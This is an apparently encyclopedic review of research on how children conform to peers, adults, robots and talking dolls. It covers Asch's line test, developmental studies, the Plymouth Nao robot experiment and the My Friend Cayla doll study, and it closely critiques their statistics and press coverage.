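# Children's Susceptibility to Conformity Pressure and Advice from AI Companions and Toys

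## What it means for a machine to influence a child

Robots, toys and chatbots now talk with children. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether these machines can change what a child judges, believes or does, and whether this influence weakens with age. The best-known experiments concern conformity, changing one's stated judgment to match what others have said.

In one experiment, at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England, a child aged between seven and nine sat at a table with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. The experimenter announced an "eye test". A screen showed one line on the left and three on the right, and everyone at the table had to say aloud which of the three was as long as the first. The robots answered before the child, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. Occasionally, a robot turned its head towards the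 child for a second and a half.

A child who repeats the robots' wrong answer may see the right one but not want to be the odd one out. She may also think that robots measure better than eyes do, or that they speak for the adult who brought them into the school. In *Children conform, adults resist*, which reports this experiment, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) concede that they do not know how participants rated the robots' eyesight, and that the experimenter's authority may have influenced how participants saw the robots. The child's motive matters because a child who only wanted to fit in should return to the right answer once the robots have left the room, whereas a child who trusted their eyesight has no reason to.

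### Four kinds of influence

In the line test, a child faces a group, and the pressure comes from the group's agreement. Nobody asks her to do anything, and she could find the answer by looking at the lines.

A different kind of influence occurs when a child believes an informant, a person or machine that offers her information. She usually cannot check what it tells her, such as the name of an unfamiliar tool or the distance to the moon. Psychologists use the term selective trust for how children choose which of several informants to believe, for instance by their past accuracy. Believing a machine can be sensible in these cases if it has been right before.

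Complying with a request need not involve belief. EBSCO's reference article *Compliance (psychology)* defines compliance as changing one's behaviour in response to a direct request. A child may put a toy in a cupboard because a robot asked her to, even though she thinks the toy belongs on the shelf.

The influence of advice within a relationship depends on the history of that relationship. A teenager who has confided in a chatbot every night for two months hears its opinion of her friends differently from a stranger's. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman used the term "identification" for something close to this, in which people accept influence for the sake of a relationship. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) revisits his model, which distinguishes identification from outward compliance and from really adopting a view.

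The four kinds of influence are easy to confuse. *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004), a review of research on compliance and conformity, traced both to the same few goals, including being accurate and staying on good terms with others. One remark can also work in several ways at once. If a chatbot tells a lonely thirteen-year-old to skip a party because the other guests do not really like her, it makes a claim she cannot check and gives advice that relies on her friendship with it. But experiments mostly isolate one kind of influence at a time, so a child who names the same wrong line as three robots has not shown that she would keep a secret for a robot.

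### Asch's line test

The Plymouth experiment copied a design that the American psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Asch gathered a group of college men in a classroom and told them they were taking a test of visual judgment. All but one were confederates, who posed as volunteers and gave the answers the experimenter had told them to give. The one real participant sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. On 6 neutral trials the confederates answered correctly, which was meant to make them seem trustworthy. On 12 critical trials they all gave the same plainly wrong answer, choosing a line that was between 0.75 and 1.75 inches too long or too short.

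Vollmer and colleagues report that participants in Asch's 1951 study went along with the group on 32% of the critical trials, and that a quarter of participants never did. In a larger series, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 123 students made errors on 36.8% of critical trials, compared with less than 1% among students who judged the same lines without hearing anyone else. The students varied widely, with 24% never yielding and 27% yielding on eight or more of the twelve trials. Most answers were still correct, and Asch insisted that the lines on the cards had influenced people more than the majority had.

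Asch then varied the group's size and unanimity. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he reported that participants erred on 3.6% of critical trials when they faced one opponent, 13.6% when they faced two and 31.8% when they faced three. Adding more opponents had little further effect. Unanimity mattered far more than numbers. When one other person in the room gave the right answers, participants erred only a quarter as often as they did against a united majority. In one variation, errors fell to 9% even though the dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice. When a participant's partner joined the majority after six trials, the participant then yielded about as often as those who had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, some of the benefit remained.

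Asch interviewed the participants afterwards and found several reasons for yielding. Some of those who yielded most had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these motives in their 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined informational influence as influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform to another's positive expectations. Normative conformity is going along with others to fit in although the right answer is plain, while informational conformity is going along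 because their answers count as evidence.

Deutsch and Gerard thought that both normative and informational influence were at work in Asch's test. Researchers often treat it as a measure of normative influence because anyone can see which line is right, but several people who agree about a plain fact are normally good evidence. To separate the two kinds, Deutsch and Gerard gave 101 students in New York 24 critical trials each. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the confederates' direction. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button, and saw the supposed answers of the rest as lights on a panel; they averaged 5.92. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, so that the students behind the partitions had team-mates to let down, the average rose to 12.47. That is strong evidence of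 normative influence. The errors that remained behind the partitions without this reward look more like informational influence, but the split is rough because some students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Writing down an answer before hearing the others reduced errors more than anonymity did. Students who did this while sitting face to face averaged 1.67 errors, even though they never had to show anyone the paper.

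### Computers as social actors

One possible explanation for why people would want to fit in with a robot is the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, proposed by the American communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. It holds that people automatically apply the rules of social life to machines, even when they know the machine has no feelings. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) drew on thirty-five studies. In one, people rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different computer did, much as people are more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Reeves and Nass argued that the brain evolved no separate response to things that only seem to be people, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. People can reason their way out of the reaction,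 they wrote, but that takes effort and is hard to keep up.

The hypothesis covers children as well as adults. Reeves and Nass wrote that social responses were "true for every group we have tested, including children". Their book opens with preschoolers who think that popcorn on a television screen will spill if someone turns the set upside down, but they rejected the common-sense view that children grow out of being taken in by media. Vollmer and colleagues inferred that, if the hypothesis is right, people of any age would give in to social pressure from robots.

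If machines influence us as people do, and adults resist other people better than children do, then adults should also resist machines better. But the hypothesis that machines influence us as people do rules out an age at which people still sway us and machines no longer can. The adults in the Plymouth study showed that pattern, yielding to three humans but not to three robots.

Tests on ordinary computers have also mostly failed to support the strong version. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) compared Canadian children aged 10 to 12 with adults on three of the original effects (politeness, praise and teamwork) and found little sign of any of them in the children. The exception was a measure of influence, in which participants chose items for surviving in a desert, read a computer's suggestions and could then revise their list. Children who had been made to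 feel part of a team with the computer changed an average of 2.30 items to match its choices, against 1.68 for children working as individuals. Adults showed no such effect, changing 1.53 items in the team condition and 1.63 as individuals. This was one significant result among many measures, and more than half of the adults were computer science students, so it only hints at an age difference.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants whose average age was about 23. The original compared two groups of ten and found average ratings of 5.6 and 4.5. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with technology that is still new to people and fades as they get used to it. If so, chatbots may still produce it. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication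 with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, argues this on the grounds that chatbots are still emerging and give richer social cues than desktop computers. That seems a fair guess, but a failed replication on desktop computers cannot confirm it.

### Devices

The research covers five kinds of machine. A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people, and researchers scripted its lines in most of the experiments. A talking toy has scripted, recorded or remotely controlled speech. A voice assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, answers spoken questions and commands through a phone or speaker. An AI toy holds open-ended conversations using a generative language model, a program that composes a new reply each time. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing social relationship.

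A result on one kind of influence may not hold for another. Three robots can form a majority, but a teddy bear with a language model inside is a single voice, and a single opponent hardly swayed the students in Asch's line test. Any influence an AI toy has on a child probably comes from the child believing what it says, doing what it asks or growing attached to it, none of which the line test measures.

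A machine's body may also affect its influence on a child. A robot can turn and look at a child who is about to disagree, while a voice assistant has no face, and children do not simply defer to it. Basu (2019), in *Why kids don’t trust Alexa*, describes a four-year-old who asked Siri what colour shirt he was wearing; his mother, the psychologist Judith Danovitch, took the question as a test of Siri's knowledge. However, Chiasson found no significant difference between handheld and desktop computers, so changing the casing may have little effect when the machine only displays text.

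The Plymouth children met their robots once, but an AI companion may talk with the same teenager for months, and researchers can't infer the effect of those months from a single session. It could even be smaller. Heyselaar cites research in which children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching but lost that advantage within three weeks, and another study in which people felt less close to a chatbot with each conversation. Researchers also know exactly what influenced the children in a scripted experiment, because every child hears the same words, whereas two children with the same AI toy may hear quite different things.

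### Ages and kinds of evidence

The evidence falls roughly into five age bands: 3 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 17, and adults. The Plymouth children belong to the 6 to 9 band and Chiasson's to the 10 to 12 band. Asch's students, who were 17 to 25 with an average age of 20, count as adults. Vollmer and colleagues tested nobody under seven, partly because younger children might not understand the line test, so experiments on preschoolers often need a different task.

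The conclusions a study can support depend on its method as much as on the children's age. An experiment can show that a machine changed what children said or did, usually over a few minutes and in a setting that adults arranged. An observation can show how children treat a device in play, but without a comparison group it cannot show what they would have done otherwise. A product test can show what a toy or chatbot will say when testers prompt it, but not how a child would respond. A survey can show how many young people report using a companion or following its advice, but, like Asch's students, they may not notice how far they have been swayed. A case report can show that a particular harm followed particular conversations, but not how common such harm is or, on its own, whether the conversations caused it.

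## How conformity to other people changes with age

Vollmer and colleagues tested seven- to nine-year-olds with three robots but not with three other children, so their experiment cannot show whether the robots sway a child more than three classmates would. Testing that would have required training children to give wrong answers convincingly, which is hard enough that most researchers choose another design. The comparison has to come from other experiments, in which children faced people.

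Those experiments found different age trends. In some, conformity fell steadily from the preschool years onwards. In others, it rose until adolescence or hardly appeared before age twelve.

### Preschoolers in public and in private

In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, Haun and Tomasello (2011) used trick picture books instead of child actors. They tested German four-year-olds in groups of four from the same kindergarten. Each child sat in a separate booth with a book. The left-hand page showed a cartoon animal in three sizes, which the experimenter called daddy, mummy and baby, and the right-hand page showed one of the three again. The children took turns to say aloud which one it was. On 12 of the 18 trials, the book of the child who answered last showed a different animal from the other three books. The first three children honestly described their own pages, but the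 fourth heard three classmates agree on an answer that looked obviously wrong to her.

The 24 children in this position gave the right answer 97% of the time when the books matched. When the books differed, they repeated the majority's answer on 37.5% of trials. Eighteen of the 24 did so at least once, and ten did so on most of these trials. Both the rate and the share of children who ever conformed were almost the same as for Asch's students.

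In a second experiment with 18 new groups, each child answered aloud when a lamp in her booth was on. When it was off, she pointed silently, so that only the experimenter knew her choice. Children followed the majority on 31.5% of conflicting trials when they spoke and on 9.3% when they pointed. On a further 4.6% of the pointing trials, they chose an animal that neither their own book nor the majority supported, so perhaps half of the apparent conformity in private was ordinary error. These results are good evidence that the conformity was mostly normative, because children who relied on their classmates' answers to work out the right animal would have pointed to the wrong one about as often as they named it. Haun and Tomasello are cautious about what the children were thinking, because children show little understanding of how to manage other people's impressions before about age eight.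 A four-year-old may simply have learned that repeating what everyone says avoids trouble.

Preschoolers also defer to adults, though not when something they want depends on the answer. In *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments* (Corriveau and Harris, 2010), three- and four-year-olds first picked the "big" line on their own, and all were correct. They then watched a video in which three adults all pointed to the wrong line. The experimenter reminded each child which line the adults had chosen and asked for the child's own choice. In the first experiment, with 40 children in Massachusetts, three-year-olds followed the adults on 21% of trials and four-year-olds on 19%. In the second, with 40 children in Buffalo, New York, the figures were 29% and 23%, and in both experiments every error matched the adults' choice.

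After each trial, the Buffalo children also had to build a bridge so that a toy rabbit could cross a river to the sticker the child preferred. Only the longest of the three strips would reach across. All 40 children chose the right strip on all four trials, including those who had just agreed with the adults that a shorter one was longest. Corriveau and Harris call this "respectful deference" and conclude that the children were never really persuaded. However, the child could see the gap that the strip had to fill, which made the bridge an easier test of belief. Children who deferred were also more likely to call the adults good at judging lines and to misremember them as having chosen correctly, so some may have deferred out of more than politeness.

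Children as young as two sometimes conform to their peers. In *Children conform to the behavior of peers*, Haun, Rekers and Tomasello (2014) let two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans work out how to solve a problem, then had each watch several members of its own species solve it another way. The children switched to the new way about half the time, and the apes almost never did. In a follow-up, the children switched much more often if the demonstrators were still in the room.

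By about age six, conformity can also change children's private opinions, at least on questions with no right answer. Sun and Yu (2016), in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, asked 41 five- and six-year-olds to rate the attractiveness of 90 women's faces. The children then saw how a group of peers had supposedly rated each face, and rated the faces again half an hour later with no peers present. The six-year-olds' ratings moved towards the group's, though by less than half a point, while the five-year-olds' ratings did not. Another 37 six-year-olds still showed an effect the next day. Sun and Yu infer that private conformity develops later than public compliance. However, the difference between the two age groups was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether five-year-olds' opinions are harder to change.

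### Moral rules and conventions

In all the tasks except the face ratings, children could check the answer for themselves. They have less evidence when deciding what behaviour is acceptable, and whether they conform then depends partly on the kind of rule.

Psychologists distinguish moral rules from social conventions. Heiphetz and Young (2016), in *Can only one person be right?*, give the examples of hitting, which breaks a moral rule, and wearing pyjamas to school, which breaks a convention. Children and adults generally think moral rules apply everywhere and always, much like facts. A convention applies only where a group keeps it, so a school can make pyjamas acceptable by announcing a pyjama day, but it couldn't make hitting acceptable by permitting it.

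A majority's opinion is therefore better evidence about conventions than about morals. If two classmates say that children may stand up during story time, they may well be right, because the group's acceptance makes it allowed. Words work similarly. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, found that when three of four people applied an unfamiliar name to one object and the fourth applied it to another, three- and four-year-olds sided with the three. This is good reasoning, since a word means whatever most speakers use it to mean. A sensible child should defer to the majority more readily on conventions than on morals, even if she doesn't want to fit in.

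In *Does children's moral compass waver under social pressure?*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested 132 American preschoolers with an average age of 3.8 years. Each child judged drawings of misbehaviour and compared the lengths of lines, first alone and then after watching a video of two other children consistently giving the wrong answer. *When to swim with or against the tide?* (Kim, 2018), a dissertation that used the same materials in Singapore, describes the drawings. Those of moral violations showed a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling another child names. Those of conventional violations showed a child taking out a toy at snack time, wearing a bathing suit to day care or standing during story time, and a boy wearing nail polish. An interviewer in the video asked whether each act was okay, and both children raised their hands to say that it was.

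The American preschoolers conformed on all three tasks, and more on conventions than on moral questions or lines. In a pilot study for the dissertation, 117 Singaporean children aged two to five conformed more on conventions and moral questions than on lines, and Kim reports no difference between conventions and moral questions. Whether children conform more on conventions than on moral questions may therefore depend on where they grow up, or on how firmly they believe in the particular rules shown in the drawings.

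An adult can have a similar effect on older children. *My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) compared 14 children who had an adult partner with 14 who had none, all aged four to ten. The adult played noughts and crosses with the child, acted silly and lost at least half the games, then called each transgression "OK" before the child answered a second time. Children with a partner changed significantly more of their answers about conventions than children without one, but not significantly more of their answers about morals. Each child answered only two moral questions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on moral judgment.

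*Sometimes, Even 3-Year-Olds Just Want to Fit In With the Group*, a Neuroscience News report on research at Duke University, describes a proposal by Tomasello and colleagues for why a three-year-old would care what strangers think is allowed. They propose that a toddler who hears "we don't hit" obeys the adult who said it. By around their third birthday, children begin to hear the "we" as a group they belong to, and follow the rule out of a sense of connection with that group. On this account, children would be open to peer pressure well before they start school.

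### Steady decline or adolescent peak

The main evidence for a steady decline is Walker and Andrade's *Conformity in the Asch Task as a Function of Age* (1996). They tested 110 Australian children and adolescents aged 3 to 17, each in a group with three others who all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Conformity decreased with age. According to Sun and Yu, 85% of the three- to five-year-olds went along with the majority, compared with 42% of the six- to eight-year-olds.

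Walker and Andrade's figure of 85% for preschoolers is doubtful. Haun and Tomasello point out that these children had only two critical trials each, partly because it is hard to instruct children that young to act as stooges. Corriveau and Harris suspect that some of them did not understand the task. The figure is also a percentage of children, whereas most of the other rates are percentages of trials. The share of children who yielded at least once was 75% among Haun and Tomasello's four-year-olds, and 33% and 55% in Corriveau and Harris's two samples. Those children had more chances to yield than Walker and Andrade's, so 85% looks even higher by comparison. If the true rate for preschoolers is closer to these other results, the drop by age eight is much smaller than it appears.

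In *Conformity as a Function of Age Level*, Costanzo and Shaw (1966) tested whether conformity increases up to adolescence and decreases afterwards. They compared people aged 7 to 9, 11 to 13, 15 to 17 and 19 to 21, apparently with 12 males and 12 females in each group. Sun and Yu describe the result as a strong curve with its peak in the middle. The youngest participants were seven, so the experiment cannot contradict a high rate of conformity among preschoolers. Its results conflict with Walker and Andrade's between about ages seven and thirteen, when conformity rose in Costanzo and Shaw's experiment but fell in Walker and Andrade's.

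Walker and Andrade argue that conformity declines with age when the right answer is clear, and that earlier researchers found otherwise because their tasks were ambiguous. People do conform more when the lines they are comparing are closer in length. But ambiguity can explain the peak only if it affects twelve-year-olds more than eight-year-olds. If it made everyone conform more by the same amount, the youngest would still conform most.

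There is some evidence that conformity changes with age. Bownds (2019), in *Watching social influence start to bias*, reproduces the summary of an experiment in which 125 children aged 6 to 14 judged moving three-dimensional figures with another person's answer available as a guide. Children began to lean systematically towards that person's answer only at around 12, whether the person was an adult or a child of the same age. The researchers analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence to a threshold. This let them distinguish a change in how children take in evidence from a change in how readily they give a particular answer. The older children's lean came partly from how they took in the evidence, which suggests that they were doing more than trying to please.

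This experiment does not contradict the finding that four-year-olds give in to three classmates, because it used only one other person, and Asch found with his students that a single opponent does little to embarrass anyone. The four-year-olds mostly wanted to avoid standing alone, whereas the twelve-year-olds seem to have treated another person's view as information.

Comparisons between studies also mix age with place and period. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, analysed 133 line-judgment studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Walker and Andrade worked thirty years after Costanzo and Shaw, and on a different continent. Conformity also varies within one country. When Corriveau and Harris combined their two experiments, Asian American preschoolers had conformed more often than white ones. They report rates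 of 40% and 18% of trials, although the figures in their table work out at 31% for the Asian American children. This gap between groups of the same age is larger than any difference they found between three- and four-year-olds.

### Who makes up the majority

Children give some majorities more weight than others. *Does the age and Familiarity of the Informant Group Influence the Tendency of 3- and 4-year-old Children to Conform?* describes an experiment in which children judged which of three drawings of tigers had the most stripes, after watching five people choose wrongly. They readily followed a majority of adults but not a majority of children. That seems to conflict with Haun and Tomasello's results, where children of the same age followed their classmates. One possible explanation is that counting stripes is hard for three-year-olds, who have good reason to think that adults count better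 than children, whereas telling a big cartoon animal from a small one, as in Haun and Tomasello's task, requires no expertise.

McGuigan and Burgess, in *Is the tendency to conform influenced by the age of the majority?*, found that 202 children aged four to six tended to copy the majority whether its members were younger than they were, the same age or older. The children watched five others open a puzzle box, four by an inefficient method and one by an efficient method. A child loses little by copying a method that works, even an inefficient one, and does not have to deny what she sees, so she may have less reason to consider who is demonstrating it.

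### Whether younger children are more susceptible

The evidence that younger children conform more is strongest for repeating an obvious mistake in front of others. In Walker and Andrade's study, this kind of conformity fell with age. The decline may continue through adulthood, since Sun and Yu cite research by Pasupathi on people aged 18 to 91 in which older participants conformed less. However, German four-year-olds conformed no more than Asch's students had, so age matters less here than people tend to assume.

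None of these experiments pressured adolescents to do something dangerous or forbidden, which is what most parents mean by peer pressure. A fifteen-year-old who contradicts three people in the line test might still get into a drunk friend's car because everyone else has. Resisting the group in the line test is poor evidence that a teenager would resist in such situations, where she risks losing her friends' approval and may want to do the thing anyway.

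The belief that children conform less as they get older is least accurate for informational conformity, where older children sometimes rely on others more and are better at judging when they should. Sun and Yu cite an experiment by Morgan and colleagues in which seven-year-olds, unlike younger children, could be swayed by a majority that was not unanimous. Children also learn to give less weight to answers that people have copied from one another. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, describe earlier work by Einav in which eight- and nine-year-olds preferred the choice of a group whose members had decided independently, while five-year-olds preferred the choice of a group whose members had first looked at each other's answers.

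Gelpí and colleagues ran three experiments with 492 participants in total. Four- and five-year-olds had to work out which of two jars some toys had come from, while a majority of informants always named the same jar. The children followed the majority equally often whether its members each had separate evidence or had all seen the same evidence, whereas adults in an earlier experiment stopped favouring a majority when all its members relied on one piece of evidence. But when the children had seen evidence of their own for the other jar, they gave that evidence more weight than an ideal statistical reasoner would have.

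A young child may stick with what she has seen for herself, but when she has seen nothing, she may treat three speakers who agree as three independent sources. Three robots running the same program are an extreme case of speakers that share a source, and a five-year-old would have trouble noticing this.

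## Conformity experiments with robots and a talking doll

The three robots at the Plymouth school all got their answers from software on the experimenter's laptop, which sent them the same wrong answer on critical trials. Vollmer and colleagues nevertheless presented them as three individuals, called Snap, Crackle and Pop. Each had its own voice and eye colour, and each blinked and moved its fingers at random moments. While explaining the task, the experimenter made eye contact with every robot as well as with the child.

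Their experiment is still the main evidence that children yield to a group of robots. News reports exaggerated the result, and the difference between children and adults is less clear-cut than the paper's title implies.

### The Plymouth experiment

Adults took the test first. The researchers recruited 60 people aged 18 to 69 through the University of Plymouth, paid them £4 each and assigned them at random to three groups of 20. One group judged the lines with only the experimenter in the room. Another sat with three human confederates, two of whom were among the researchers. The first confederate read the scripted answer off a laptop, and the others repeated it. The last group sat with three Nao robots, which the researchers raised on plastic boxes so that the height of the robots' faces relative to an adult's would be about the same as it would later be relative to a child's.

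Everyone judged 18 sets of lines, with the same line lengths and the same mix of 12 critical and 6 neutral trials that Asch had used. Accuracy should fall on both kinds of trial if the presence of others merely makes people nervous, but only on the critical trials if people are following the others.

Adults who sat with human confederates did significantly worse on the critical trials than adults working alone, but not on the neutral ones. Of their wrong answers on critical trials, 83% matched the confederates'. Vollmer and colleagues do not give the number of errors in their main text, but the test statistic they report (a chi-squared of 15.114) fits 29 matching answers out of 35 errors. The 20 adults faced 240 critical trials in total, so they went along with the confederates on about 12%, roughly a third of the rate in Asch's experiments. Adults who sat with the robots showed no significant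 drop in accuracy on either kind of trial.

Forty-three children from two classes, with an average age of 8.5, took the test in a spare classroom over a single school day. They were randomly assigned to judge the lines alone (21 children) or with the robots (22 children). The children with the robots were less accurate on the critical trials than those working alone. They were slightly more accurate on the neutral trials, though that difference could easily be chance. At the end, the experimenter told the children that the robots had been trying to "trick" them.

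The children's errors suggest that the three talking robots did more than distract them. Each set had two wrong lines, and a distracted child should pick either about equally often, but in 74% of the errors on critical trials, the child chose the line the robots had named. Vollmer and colleagues reject distraction as an explanation because accuracy did not fall on the neutral trials. This is weaker evidence, because the robots gave the right answer on those trials, which could have made up for any distraction they caused.

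### How often the children followed the robots

The 74% figure became the most misreported part of the study. The University of Plymouth's press release correctly reported that children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, and that 74% of the wrong answers matched the robots'. Digital Trends' *Robots can peer pressure kids* instead reported that 74% of a sample of 43 children gave the robots' answer, although 21 of the 43 never sat with a robot. Bower, writing for Science News, mistook the figure for a share of trials and reported that the children agreed with three-quarters of the robots' wrong answers. Children who did that would have scored at most 25% on the critical trials.

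About a quarter of the children's wrong answers did not match the robots', although Euronews (2018) reported that they "almost always" did. When the robots gave wrong answers, the children mostly did not follow them. Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, overstated the result when he said that the children "just followed the robots", a remark that Smithsonian Magazine reprinted.

A better estimate can be worked out from the published figures. The 22 children with robots faced 12 critical trials each, or 264 in total. The paper's test statistic for the 74% of errors that matched the robots' answer (a chi-squared of 14.785) fits 48 matches out of 65 errors. Sixty-five errors in 264 trials is an error rate of 25%, which agrees with the university's score of 75% and confirms that the score refers to the critical trials. The children therefore gave the robots' wrong answer on 18% of critical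 trials, an average of about 2.2 of each child's 12.

Some of those 2.2 answers would have been wrong anyway. Children working alone got 13% wrong, or about 1.6 errors in 12 trials. If they split their errors evenly between the two wrong lines, 0.8 would have fallen on the line that the robots named for the other group. Subtracting 0.8 from 2.2 leaves 1.4 answers per child that the robots seem to have changed.

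The even split is an assumption, but the other errors support it. Children with the robots chose the remaining wrong line 17 times, or about 0.8 times each, as an even split predicts. Without that assumption, the estimate could be as low as 0.6 answers per child, if every error made alone would have fallen on the robots' line, or as high as 2.2, if none would have.

So the robots changed the average child's answer once or twice in twelve attempts. Human confederates had about as large an effect on the adults, who got roughly 15% of critical trials wrong in company and almost none alone. But a few children may have followed the robots most of the time while the rest ignored them, as happened among Asch's students. The paper's main text has no count of how many children ever yielded. The test of the 74% also treats the 65 errors as independent. If a handful of children made most of them, the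 result is less certain than the test implies.

### Children and adults compared

*Children conform, adults resist* reports an experiment in which three small robots swayed pupils at one school but had no detectable effect on 20 adults. The results support both parts of the title for the people and robots tested. They are much weaker evidence that age caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

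Justine Cassell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in The Next Web's *Scientists just ‘proved’ that it’s easier to influence children with robots* (2018) that a Nao looks and sounds like a child. The three robots were therefore like classmates to the pupils but like eight-year-olds to the adults. Cassell argued that the researchers should have compared adults facing these robots with adults facing real children. If adults also ignore three real children who give wrong answers, their resistance to the Naos is weak evidence of how they respond to machines. Vollmer partly agreed, saying in Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018) that the robots' size might explain why they failed to influence adults. The plastic boxes corrected for height, but the robots still looked just as childlike.

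The two groups also received different explanations of the task. The children were told that they were taking an eye test. The adults who sat with robots read on an information sheet that the study was investigating visual discrimination "in humans and robots". An adult who had read this could have taken a robot's mistake as evidence about robots rather than about the lines. This is consistent with what Belpaeme told Digital Trends, that adults gave the robot a puzzled look and then gave the correct answer.

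The pressure on the children may have come partly from the authority of the adult who had brought the robots into their school, introduced them by name and treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to this adult through the robots, but argue that this would still count as peer pressure, because robots usually belong to somebody and may act as that person's proxy. Their argument is fair for a robot that a teacher sets up in a classroom, but less convincing for one in a child's bedroom, where no adult is present who seems to vouch for each answer.

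No children took the test with human peers, so Silicon Republic's *Children are more easily influenced by robots than humans, study finds* reported a comparison that nobody had made. Results from other studies cannot supply it, because Walker and Andrade's 42% for six- to eight-year-olds, which Sun and Yu cite, is a share of children, whereas the 18% at Plymouth is a share of trials.

The samples were small as well. The researchers calculated that the children's experiment had a little over a 71% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The adult experiment had a 78% chance of detecting an effect of similar size. It could easily have missed a modest influence on adults, so "resist" here means that the robots had no large effect. The researchers analysed the two experiments separately and never tested whether the age groups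 differed. Nobody aged 10 to 17 took part, so the study cannot show when resistance begins or whether it develops gradually.

### A doll that approved of hitting

*My Doll Says It's OK*, the other 2018 experiment, tested a single toy instead of a group of robots, with questions about behaviour instead of lines. Williams and colleagues used My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that looked and sounded like a toddler. Cayla could not see or move. A researcher controlled its speech through a phone app, so every child heard the same few recorded phrases.

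The study had 40 participants aged 4 to 10. Twelve had Cayla as a partner, and the rest had an adult or nobody. Each child first sat alone and answered on a tablet whether five acts were "OK or not OK". Two acts broke moral rules (teasing and hitting another child) and three broke conventions (for example, standing during story time). Cayla or the adult then played noughts and crosses with the child and called every act "OK" before the child answered again. Neither partner argued if the child disagreed. The researchers counted how often a child switched from "not OK" to "OK".

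Children with Cayla switched answers significantly more often than children with no partner, though the effect was less clear than with the adult. Unexpectedly, Cayla shifted children's answers significantly on the moral questions (p = 0.033) but not on the conventions (p = 0.142). The adult had shifted answers on conventions but not clearly on morals, consistent with what Kim and colleagues found with peers on video.

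This result is too weak to show that a doll can talk children out of thinking it wrong to hit when an adult cannot. Twelve children answering two moral questions gave at most 24 answers. Williams and colleagues also ran six tests, comparing each kind of partner with no partner on three measures, and with that many tests a p-value of 0.033 is not unusual even if the partners had no effect. They report no test of whether Cayla affected moral answers more than answers about conventions, and they say that children with the doll changed the two kinds of answer almost equally often. The safest reading is that Cayla had some influence, but that its apparently larger effect on moral answers may be due to chance.

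Williams and colleagues suggest that some children may have been testing the doll, which would make the moral shift even less worrying. One child, whom they call Jamie, stared at Cayla after it approved of teasing, and answered "Not OK". When Cayla approved of the next act too, Jamie looked at it again, answered "OK" and did the same for the next two questions. Jamie may have been curious to see what the doll would do. The researchers cite work by Forlizzi and colleagues in which people broke social norms more readily near a robot, partly because it did not judge them. No one asked the children the questions again after Cayla was gone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had changed their opinions or were playing a game.

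The second explanation, for the conventions, is that some children seem to have decided that Cayla did not know how to behave and needed teaching. They scolded it as they might a younger sibling, and a child has little reason to trust a toddler about the rules of day care. Both explanations could be true of different children. The children's ratings of the doll's intelligence, truthfulness and resemblance to a person cannot help test either one, because they had no relation to how much the children conformed. Avery, who never conformed and kept telling Cayla it was wrong, afterwards rated it as always truthful and called it "a very nice doll".

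The researchers then tried something closer to real misbehaviour. They gave 31 of the children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look in it, and left the room for five minutes. The partner prompted the child once a minute, at first only mentioning that there was a surprise in the box. In the fourth prompt the partner suggested that looking would be OK, and in the fifth the partner told the child to look inside.

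| Partner | Children | Average wait before opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 min 53 s |
| Adult | 12 | 3 min 51 s |
| Cayla | 8 | 4 min 58 s |

Eight children opened the box early, six of them with the adult. Almost half of the children with the adult admitted by the end that they wanted to open it, compared with one child with Cayla. Casey told the doll it was "being very naughty" and moved the box out of its reach, although the doll could not move.

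Cayla was clearly ineffective at tempting children, but eight children are too few to show that such a doll is harmless. A doll that could tempt one child in five would still tempt no more than one in a group of eight about half the time. The adult also had a better chance to build rapport than Cayla, which had only a few recorded lines and a few minutes with the children. The adult had joked around and lost games on purpose, and Williams and colleagues credit the adult's success mostly to the resulting rapport. They expect a toy to be more persuasive if it sounds like an adult or if children spend longer with it.

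### When adults follow robots

Other researchers have tested whether adults conform to groups of robots, and several found that they do. The results depend heavily on whether the right answer is obvious.

Before the Plymouth study, *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) recreated Asch's test in New Zealand with four Nao robots, which wore individual outfits and played recordings of human voices. According to Vollmer and colleagues, adults followed human confederates but not robots, whether or not the lines were easy to tell apart. Williams and colleagues say the experiment found conformity to robots on ambiguous questions, but two other research groups that cite it agree with Vollmer's account.

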